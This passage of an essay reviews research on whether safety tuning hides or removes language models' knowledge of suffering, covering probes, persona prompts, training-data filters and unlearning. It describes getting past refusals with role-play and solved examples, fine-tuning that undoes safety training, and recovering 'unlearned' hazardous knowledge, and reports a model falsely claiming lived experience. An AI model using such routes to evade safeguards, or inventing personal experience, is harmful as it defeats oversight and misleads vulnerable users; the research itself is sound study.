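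The sadder readings sometimes came with blunter replies. One user had stopped talking to most people and relied on the model instead. The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern. The tuned model, which had higher "weary" and "gloomy" readings, described the isolation as a warning sign almost immediately.

Readings taken just before the reply mostly reflect the reply to come. In a check on eight other prompts, they correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Many of the challenging prompts were also about the assistant itself, such as questions about its being retired, or excessive praise of it. A rise in "hurt" on those prompts doesn't mean that the model got better at recognising a patient's hurt, and the figures don't show that it got worse.

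Sofroniew and colleagues took the directions from the tuned model and applied them to the base model, assuming that each direction represents the same thing in both. If the base model encodes brooding along a somewhat different direction, this method would underestimate brooding in the base model, and some of the apparent increase after tuning would be an artefact of the measurement.

Another of their results supports the assumption. They steered both models by adding emotion directions and measured how the models' preferences among activities changed. In both models, directions that were more active for preferred activities also tended to make activities more attractive when added, with correlations of 0.87 in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one. The directions therefore affected the two models similarly, at least in their preferences.

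### Probes trained on one model and tested on the other

A stricter test is to train a probe on the base model and apply it, unchanged, to the tuned one. This can work only if the information is still in roughly the same place. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) reports this test on questions that tuned models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. These questions are a stand-in for suffering, and many have no sound answer. The aim was to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was true.

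They got the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B to answer by using either five solved examples or a role-play in which the model speaks as an unfiltered character. Then they gave each model a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and saved the activation at the last token. Using only that activation, a linear regression predicted the number the model had given.

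For occupations, the predictions typically correlated with Gemma 2 9B's answers at about 0.7, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. The smaller models did worse. The published figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test data.

For the transfer test, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained the regression on the base model's activations and answers, and needed no tricks to get those answers. They then used that regression to predict the tuned model's answers from the tuned model's activations. On many questions it did about as well as a regression trained on the tuned model itself, with the best results for countries. This is good evidence that tuning left this information largely in place and blocked only its expression.

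Transfer failed most clearly for political figures and made-up names. It was also less reliable for answers obtained through the role-play than for those obtained with solved examples. Some of these failures are weak evidence about tuning, because the probe trained on the tuned model often did badly on the same questions. A model presumably has no stable belief about a person who doesn't exist, so it may invent a different number each time the prompt changes. Failures are more informative when a probe trained on the tuned model worked and one trained on the base model didn't, because the information was present but tuning may have moved or altered it.

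Shrivastava and Holtzman also checked whether the models use this information. They had the tuned models compare up to 15,000 pairs of countries, occupations or politicians on each question and turned the choices into a ranking. For the IQ and the share of women in different occupations, Gemma 2 9B's rankings correlated at more than 0.7 with the probe's predictions. A model that refuses to state a number may therefore still use it to answer another question, although the researchers had to get around refusals for the comparisons too.

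Their probes predict a single number for each country or occupation, and they note that they didn't test qualitative information. The same method could test whether Keeman's emotion probes carry over from base to tuned models. Keeman instead tested whether probes carry over from one kind of text to another. A probe trained on the vignettes identified emotions in the crowdsourced texts with an AUC of 0.947 in base Llama-3-8B and 0.950 in the tuned version.

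### Recognising a sufferer and speaking as one

These results support the view that tuned models still recognise suffering, but predicting what a sufferer would say next takes much more information. A label that picks one of eight emotions contains at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). "Grief" fits both a widow whose phone company wiped her husband's last voicemail and a leaflet about bereavement. A model could still label both correctly after losing all the information that distinguishes them.

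Steering a model with a pain direction alone produces expressions of distress but few references to physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction while models continued dull sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the researchers increased the strength, both base and tuned models went from expressing vague discomfort to calling themselves worthless or a failure, and at the highest strengths they produced repetition or nonsense. The models almost never mentioned a body. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9 percent of the tuned models' texts and 0.8 percent of the base models'. In Ferrara's similar test on tuned Llama, none of 160 texts contained a word for physical pain.

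No patient would recognize this text as an account of living with nerve pain. Base models produced the same generic despair, so tuning didn't cause it. The direction is an average over many kinds of pain, so it can't contain the details of one person's life, such as trouble with stairs or a husband who stopped asking about the pain.

Models do encode some finer detail, such as which person in a passage feels which emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again, while its representation of the other person's emotion stayed low. A model needs this kind of tracking, among other things, to continue a story about a patient and her husband. The researchers didn't run the test on the base model, so the result can't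 show how tuning affected this tracking.

They also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character feels but may not express, using dialogues written for the purpose. On held-out dialogues in which the character hid the emotion, the probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 76 percent of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. A probe that scores well on composed scenes may still fail on a real forum post, and control tasks, which check what a probe can learn from arbitrary labels, wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

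A better test for testimony would use real accounts and predict how they continue. Researchers could cut patients' posts in half, give both models the first halves, and train a probe on the base model's activations to predict whether the second half turns to guilt, anger or acceptance. The probe would have to beat the same prediction made from static word vectors to show that it was picking up more than word association. Researchers could then apply it unchanged to the tuned model. If it worked equally well, the tuned model would still carry information about where a sufferer's account was heading, even if its own continuations always turned to acceptance. If it failed, they would need to train a new probe on the tuned model to find out whether the information was still there but encoded differently.

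## Is what comes back knowledge from testimony, or invention?

If a prefilled opening or a persona prompt gets a convincing account of nerve pain out of a tuned model, the account may not be knowledge that tuning had hidden. The opening or prompt may have supplied the content, or the model may have made up a generic patient. Probes and fine-tuning can also seem to recover hidden knowledge when they haven't, so each method needs its own check.

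### Openings and examples that give the answer away

An opening such as "Six years now. I plan the day around the stairs" contains enough information for any reader, with or without nerve pain, to guess that the writer tires easily and turns down invitations. *Representing Chronic Pain Experiences Through Manual and AI-Driven Vignettes* reports an extreme case, in which ChatGPT wrote short portraits of a student with chronic pain that closely resembled portraits written by hand. ChatGPT worked from the student's own video blogs, so the portraits show how well it summarises an account, not what it learned about pain in pretraining.

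Researchers could control for this by asking people who have never had chronic pain to continue the same opening. Suppose patients list 40 things that are typical of life with nerve pain and that the opening doesn't imply. If the model's continuations mention 18 of them and the volunteers' mention 15, common sense could explain most of the model's success. If the volunteers' mention only four, the model probably learned the rest of its 18 from its training text.

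Another check is to prefill an opening about an illness that doesn't exist. If the model writes as richly about that illness as it does about nerve pain, it must be borrowing details from real illnesses, so a rich account of nerve pain isn't evidence that the details belong to nerve pain. Solved examples can also give away content, so the researchers who tested Qwen3 on censored history used examples about unrelated subjects.

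Fine-tuning is harder to control for because it also teaches the model new things. Eeyore's 3,042 conversations may have been enough to teach Llama how depressed people write. Researchers could reduce this risk by training a model only on accounts of bereavement and testing it on nerve pain.

A stricter control needs a second model, pretrained on text without any testimony. If the same few thousand conversations made both models equally convincing, the models probably learned this from the conversations. If the second model needed many more conversations to become as convincing, the first was drawing on what it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining a second model is expensive, but a small one might be enough.

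### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is also a small model that learns from examples, so it may learn a task that the language model's activations don't meaningfully reflect. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same throughout, so "stairs" might always count as a verb and "pain" as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label.

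They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the largest one learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Small differences in probe accuracy between a base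 and a tuned model could be misleading in the same way.

To adapt the test to testimony, researchers have to tie the random labels to something that recurs across posts. If they gave every patient's post its own random label, nothing the probe memorised would apply to new posts, and even a very flexible probe would score at chance. For a probe that predicts whether a post will turn to guilt, anger or acceptance, they could assign one of the three at random to each illness, so that all posts about nerve pain count as "guilt" and all posts about migraine as "anger". If the probe scored 80 percent on the real labels and 75 percent on the random ones, it might be doing little more than recognising the illness.

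Researchers could also shuffle the real labels among posts about the same illness, so the probe could learn only how each illness usually ends. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control on models solving problems step by step, grouping examples by position in the chain of reasoning instead of by illness. On average, probes trained on the real labels had an AUC 0.284 higher than probes trained on shuffled labels in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

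*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but a control task always gives it the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe learned 74.5 percent of the random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. A high control score is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the probe's success is meaningless.

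A probe can also fail on a model that has lost nothing. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that two models with identical outputs can have different final-layer activations, related by a linear transformation. A probe trained on one model may then fail on the other until researchers convert the probe. Some of the transfer failures that Shrivastava and Holtzman found between base and tuned models could have a similar cause.

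### Accounts that an outsider could have written

A persona prompt may elicit other people's idea of a patient. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that this is likely, because web text is rarely labelled with its author's identity. When a text mentions "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted.

They tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from people who belonged to the group and imitations by people who didn't. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, answered the same questions from each group's perspective, 100 times per question. They then used six measures of similarity to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

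The question closest to testimony asked what it is like to be a person with a given identity in American society today. Of the 24 comparisons for each identity (four models on six measures), the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The pattern was consistent only for these three groups. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which sounds like a sighted person's idea of what blindness changes.

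Models asked to answer as a Black person often came closer to that group's own answers when the prompt gave a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man". The label "a woman with nerve pain" probably has the same weakness, because leaflets and newspaper features use such labels more than patients do. A patient posting on a forum just describes her difficulties, such as trouble with the stairs. Starting the model's answer with a sentence written as she would write it may therefore bring back more testimony than a persona prompt, although it also supplies more of the content.

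The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on a rating scale. Sampling with more randomness didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. The models date from 2023, but the problem persists. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated versions of real people varied less than those people did on 154 of 164 outcomes.

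Wang and colleagues blame this flattening on the next-token penalty, which they think rewards the likeliest answer. That explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70 percent of widows write about guilt and 30 percent about relief. If a model gives guilt the probability *p*, its average penalty is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7, not at *p* = 1. A model trained this way should reproduce the mix, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did give survey answers that were more spread out than people's. Later training is a likelier cause, though refusal training can't be the whole of it. One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was tuned without moralising replies and still gave flat answers.

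### Too cheerful, or too vague

Disability is a closer stand-in for suffering than political opinion. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models write 1,080 social media posts as people with a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared these with 1,250 Reddit posts by people with disabilities. A word-based sentiment measure rated at least 96 percent of each model's posts as positive and 53 percent of the Reddit posts as negative. A classifier flagged signs of depression in 47 percent of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when it was writing as someone with depression. Words typical of the Reddit posts included "job", "pain" and "worse", while those typical of the models' posts included "community", "journey" and "grateful".

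The prompts exaggerate the contrast because they called for self-introductions on social media, where people tend to be more cheerful than on a forum they visit for help.

Sad words alone wouldn't make such accounts convincing. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, had three models reply as fellow caregivers to posts by people caring for relatives with dementia. Negative emotion words made up 3.8 percent of the words in the models' replies, compared with 1.9 percent in real caregivers' replies. But the models used "I" and "me" 78 percent less and language about the past 61 percent less. They named feelings, while the caregivers described events. One caregiver wrote that they had thought turning off the stove would be enough, until their mother found another way to use it. GPT-4o mini, responding to a worry about scams, praised the user's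 protective instincts.

Llama 3.1 8B claimed experience, with lines such as "I've been in similar situations", but rarely supported these claims with a concrete event. The claims are plainly invented. The lack of concrete events doesn't show that the model lacks such stories, because the prompts followed protocols approved by clinicians and may have discouraged longer stories.

### What readers with the condition can judge

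People who know a condition well notice some of these faults. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers talked with simulated people with Down syndrome and found much of the content accurate, but complained that the characters were always happy and spoke in long, polished sentences. One caregiver said a reply was "actually the right advice", though a person with Down syndrome would never put it that way. These judgments came from caregivers rather than people with Down syndrome, and the subject is only partly suffering.

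Sufferers' approval is weaker evidence of knowledge from testimony than it might seem. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people with eating disorders a chatbot prompted to play someone who had recovered from one. It described its binges and the self-blame that followed. The participants knew the stories were simulated, yet many believed they were based on real people's recoveries. One thought the developers had collected data from people who had had eating disorders, but the stories were produced by a persona prompt.

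The participants may have been right in a loose sense, since the model had presumably trained on many such accounts. But a generic recovery story could have comforted them just as much. Eighteen felt a stronger bond with this chatbot, while only two felt a stronger bond with one that gave similar advice but had no history of its own. Some found its stories short on detail, and that complaint is better evidence of where the stories came from than the praise is.

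Model-written accounts easily get high ratings for authenticity. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), 31 older adults rated model-written health stories between 6.35 and 6.71 out of 7 for authenticity. Patients may be easier to convince than clinicians. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, patients found a simulated patient authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, compared with 6 of 12 for clinicians.

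Wang and colleagues' design suggests a better test. Researchers could mix a model's accounts of nerve pain with accounts by patients and imitations by healthy people, then ask other patients to sort them without knowing who wrote what. If the judges kept putting the model's accounts with the imitations, the persona prompt would have recovered a stereotype.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the words the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo 2 32B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, including the post-training examples, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. The search is fast because the researchers indexed every position in the text in advance, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there,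 so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training text. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These are usually long or contain rare words, so the tool would probably keep "The phone company wiped it" but not "I miss him." Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation.

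Suppose a model writes the line about the voicemail, and the tool finds the same words in a widow's blog. The match proves the words were in the training text and shows what kind of document contained them. A blog from the pretraining data would support the view that the model's account draws on testimony. If the words came instead from an example reply used in post-training, the developers may have taught the model that line.

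The match doesn't prove that the model learned the line from that blog. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. The same words may appear on hundreds of pages, or the model may have put them together itself. To show that the blog mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it. Influence functions, which estimate such effects without retraining, require too much computation for trillions of tokens. A model may also copy a widow's sentence exactly without being able to write a plausible next one.

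Finding no match proves even less than finding one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested a provenance-tracking tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but in longer ones each new name broke the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. If a model paraphrased a widow's story, the tool would have similar trouble finding the source.

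Posts that patients wrote after the developers collected the training text would be a useful baseline. Comparing them with patients' earlier writing would show how often people in pain happen to use the same phrases. If the model's accounts matched the earlier writing far more often than the new posts did, the model would probably be copying.

### Can testimony convey what pain is like?

Even an account that passed all these checks would face the philosophical objection that testimony can't convey what pain is like. If that is right, a base model never learned what pain is like from testimony, and tuning had no such knowledge to hide.

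The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. The argument, as summarised in *Knowledge argument* (Alter, 2017), is that Mary learns what it is like to see colours when she leaves the room, so the complete physical truth left something out, and physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. Jackson later retracted the argument, but many philosophers still accept that Mary learns something when she leaves. If knowing all the physical facts didn't teach her what seeing colours is like, reading forum posts presumably wouldn't teach someone who had never felt pain what pain is like.

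Some philosophers accept that step but reject Jackson's conclusion about physics and consciousness. On their view, as on his, the base model never knew what pain is like, so tuning could not have removed that knowledge. Others deny that Mary learns anything. On their view, a complete description could convey what pain is like, so it makes sense to ask whether tuning removed that knowledge. Even then, it is doubtful that a base model had it, because forum posts are nowhere near a complete description.

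L. A. Paul applies a similar idea to decisions. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines being urged to become a vampire by people who have done it and love it, but who answer requests for details with "You have to become a vampire to know what it's like." Paul's main real example is having a child. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, parenthood also changes what people care about, so other parents can't tell you what it will be like to be you afterwards. Lasting pain may well be such an experience. If so, someone considering a risky back operation could not learn what life would be like if it went wrong from any number of patients' posts, or from a model trained on them.

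Yet people read books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently to learn what war is like. The philosopher Yuri Cath examines this puzzle in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, and argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. Paul's argument may therefore conflate two degrees. The fullest knowledge may require having the experience, but a decision might need only a lesser degree, which testimony could provide.

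This reply may work better for people than for models. Someone who has had a toothache can imagine one that never stops, but nobody has shown that a model has any such experience to build on. If models can acquire a lesser degree of this knowledge anyway, tuning could hide or remove it.

*Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* offers a reply that doesn't depend on imagination. Even if a woman can't know in advance what motherhood is like, she can decide rationally by relying on what mothers say about its value. The paper considers the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. People in pain may be unreliable too, for instance if they have forgotten what life was like before. But they can say whether they would have the operation again, and a reader can understand the answer without having experienced pain.

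Much of what sufferers tell one another is of this kind. Goel and colleagues sorted 1,000 replies from dementia caregivers. The most common stories were about dealing with doctors, care homes and insurers (25.7 percent), followed by stories of grief (19.3 percent) and advice based on experience (18.2 percent). Someone who has never looked after a parent can learn from these replies what to ask a care home, what caregivers fear, and that many feel guilty about needing help.

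Jackson's and Paul's arguments therefore leave open whether tuning hides or removes what sufferers fear, need and regret. A model can get these badly wrong without losing anything about how pain feels. If most patients in the training text regretted their back operations, but every patient the tuned model plays has accepted the result, its answers would mislead someone deciding whether to have the operation.

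## What knowledge about suffering is really absent from a model?

If every pain patient a tuned model plays has accepted a failed operation, safety tuning may not be the reason angry patients are missing. Their posts may never have been in the base model's training data, or some other kind of training may have destroyed what the model learned from them. Audits of training text give fairly direct evidence about whose accounts of suffering are missing. Experiments on removing knowledge give less direct evidence because they test other subjects, mainly biology, historical dates and maths.

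### Pages lost to a single word

Developers filter web pages before training models on them. To build C4, a collection of web pages used for several early language models, its developers took Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and dropped every page containing any word on a public blocklist. The list, originally meant to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "sex".

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to exclude a page. If each word has the same small chance *q* of being on the list, a page of *n* words is kept with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.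 With *q* at 1 in 5,000, a 400-word forum post has a 92 percent chance of being kept, and a 5,000-word memoir chapter has a 37 percent chance.

Only 31 percent of a sample of pages removed by the blocklist fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine and health, law, and politics. Removal rates also varied by dialect. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages that a statistical model classed as African American English, 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English.

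The account from the woman with nerve pain would probably get through this filter, unless she mentioned how the pain had affected her sex life. A survivor of sexual abuse could hardly describe the abuse without using a listed word.

### Whose writing counts as good?

Many developers also use quality filters, which score pages and discard those with low scores. Some filters apply fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols. Others are classifiers trained to distinguish pages in a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, so "quality" means resemblance to that collection.

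In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. One set of fixed rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. Counsellors and psychotherapists were among the least affected groups, losing 16 and 17 percent of their pages.

Some classifiers discarded personal writing more often than other pages. When Lucy and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites discarded 21 percent of the pages in a cluster of blogs. One trained on Wikipedia itself discarded 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 20 percent of pages by dental assistants. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs also tended to score lower, though the effect was small.

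A counsellor's page about bereavement is therefore more likely to end up in a model's training data than a dental assistant's blog about her own bereavement. But these figures don't cover forums, where many first-hand accounts appear.

### Filters for self-harm and abuse

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about their filters, with recent reports giving generic descriptions or none. They also ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap comes from mentions of pornographic actors, the occupation most often removed among Western women.

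The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences flagged by another, which was used for the Dolma collection. Whether a model is trained on a particular account of abuse may depend on which filter its developer chose.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) looked for self-harm and sexual content in a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer open collection. They had GPT-4o label a page "toxic" if it promoted a harm and "topical" if it only discussed one. The table gives percentages of all pages.

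| Collection | Self-harm, toxic | Self-harm, topical | Sexual, toxic | Sexual, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| C4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FineWeb | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

FineWeb contains a larger share of self-harm pages than the raw web does, so not all open collections remove the subject. But Mendu and colleagues propose removing toxic pages, and their categories have no obvious place for personal writing by someone who is suffering. Their examples of topical text are recovery programmes and clinical guidelines, while extreme dieting and suicidal ideation make up 91 percent of the self-harm pages labelled toxic. A filter built on these labels could easily keep clinical guidelines but discard a post by someone who says he wants to die, even though he isn't promoting anything.

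The labels are also unreliable for this subject. On a small set of expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o's precision for toxic self-harm was 0.59, so about seven out of 17 flags were wrong. Mendu and colleagues haven't trained a model on text filtered this way, and their audit doesn't show that any developer has adopted the filter.

These audits suggest that testimony about sexual violence, self-harm and eating disorders is the most likely to be missing, especially if it is long or written in a dialect that filters penalise. Testimony about chronic pain is probably less likely to be missing. People too ill to write about their lives leave no written testimony to filter.

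### Leaving a subject out on purpose

The experiment that comes closest to deliberately removing knowledge of illness is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). They tried to keep medical ability out of models by filtering individual tokens from the pretraining text. This did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. In their largest models, filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

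The filtered models could still be trained to behave as assistants on medical subjects. A model could therefore know very little about nerve pain but learn to respond politely to questions about it and suggest a specialist. In an ordinary chat, it might look just like a model whose safety tuning had hidden what it knew.

The clearest evidence that such gaps can last comes from research on hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models that outsiders couldn't easily retrain for dangerous uses. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the midtraining documents.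 They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps by guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, or roughly 2,300 novels, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is small by pretraining standards. Good text on hazardous biology is also expensive to assemble, while anyone can collect posts about suffering from a patients' forum.

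The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Similarly, a model that had never seen testimony about nerve pain might write a good account of it after reading five patients' posts in its prompt.

Filtering probably could not remove testimony as cleanly as it removed biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Testimony involves both, so a model trained without posts about nerve pain might never learn that the weight of a bedsheet can be unbearable, but it would still learn about exhaustion and strained marriages from other writers. If asked to write as a patient with nerve pain, it would probably write fluently but get the details wrong.

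### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Filtering requires pretraining a model again, so researchers have also tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a finished model. One method trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable while preserving its performance on other text. Another scrambles the activations that the unwanted text produces, and a third trains the model on wrong answers.

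Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, the model's weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the answer had been 1949. In symbols,

I( *U*(θ); *Y* ) = 0,

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ the original weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and I the information that one quantity carries about another.

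Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they devised a test. They took facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the other 157. The retraining facts contain no clue to the test facts. If the model can suddenly answer the test questions, the answers must still have been in its weights, and retraining has only undone the habit of withholding them. The measure is

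recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

The unlearning methods mostly hid the facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. When unlearning did little harm to the model's other abilities, the recovery rate for these facts was at least 88 percent with every method.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on facts they could be confident were only hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays were still in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83 percent.

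In another experiment, they taught the model birthdays through fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods seemed to work. The recovery rate after retraining was below 35 percent, so accuracy must have been too. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. What a model learns late may be easier to remove than what it learns in pretraining, but this experiment tested only one set of facts.

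Failing to recover knowledge from a model doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because each fact might be hidden in a different place. Probes are even less reliable for testing removal. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly when unlearning has scrambled a model's activations, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the information.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a newer experiment with similar logic. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of suppressing knowledge after pretraining, to their unfiltered model, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text chosen without regard to biology. The hazardous knowledge quickly returned, although this text was very unlikely to have taught it. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

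### The same test for chronic pain

Researchers could apply the test to chronic pain by asking patients for 500 details of life with nerve pain that outsiders rarely guess. They could turn each detail into a question with two options, retrain both the base model and the tuned model on 400 of the questions, and test them on the other 100. If the base model then scored 80 percent and the tuned model 76 percent, the recovery rate would be 76/80, or 95 percent.

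That would be weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, because details of an illness, unlike birthdays, can be guessed from one another. Someone who learns that a bedsheet hurts can guess that socks do too. The researchers would need to give the same 400 questions to a model pretrained without testimony. A score of 55 percent on the remaining questions would mean that most of the tuned model's knowledge came from pretraining, while a score of 74 percent would mean that the answers could be guessed from the retraining.

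The test can't be used for the ability to write in a patient's voice. Deeb and Roger say it doesn't work for abilities such as programming, because examples that bring back part of a skill also teach the rest. Four hundred sentences written by patients would likewise teach a model how patients write.

Two experiments on safety tuning and censorship come close to this design. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, and it began to comply with many kinds of harmful requests, far more than it could have learned from those examples. In a small Qwen model, honesty training on unrelated subjects brought back facts about censored history. In both cases, the earlier safety tuning or censorship had mostly hidden what the model had learned rather than removed it. Unlearning usually has the same effect.

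### Forgetting that nobody intended

Training a model for one purpose can also damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) took two small models that had already been tuned, fine-tuned each on seven separate tasks, and ran nine unrelated tests on each of the 14 resulting models. Thirteen got worse on at least one test. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent on grade-school maths.

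Average scores would have hidden much of this, since 30 of the 126 scores fell by at least three percentage points and 55 rose by at least that much. Fine-tuning also weakened safety training. A Llama model refused 88.0 percent of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on a test of what pronouns refer to, and 75.5 percent afterward.

The model may have scored 1.1 percent because fine-tuning changed how it approached or worded its answers, rather than because it had lost its knowledge of maths. Abro and Tahir repaired most of the damage by keeping only the strongest patterns in the changes to the weights and undoing the rest. But the repair needs a copy of the original weights, so its success isn't evidence that the damaged model still had the ability on its own.

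Forgetting seems milder when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counts the questions a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards separately from those that changed the other way. A model that scores 60 out of 100 both before and after may still have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. By this count, post-training a base model caused low to moderate forgetting overall, along with moderate to large gains in maths and logic.

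Safety tuning could remove some testimony in the same way, without anyone intending it. Developers test maths, so they notice when maths scores collapse. They have no comparable test of whether a model still knows what widows write about. If a model that could describe ten kinds of grief could describe only seven after tuning, no score they publish would show the loss.

### What each kind of absence leaves behind

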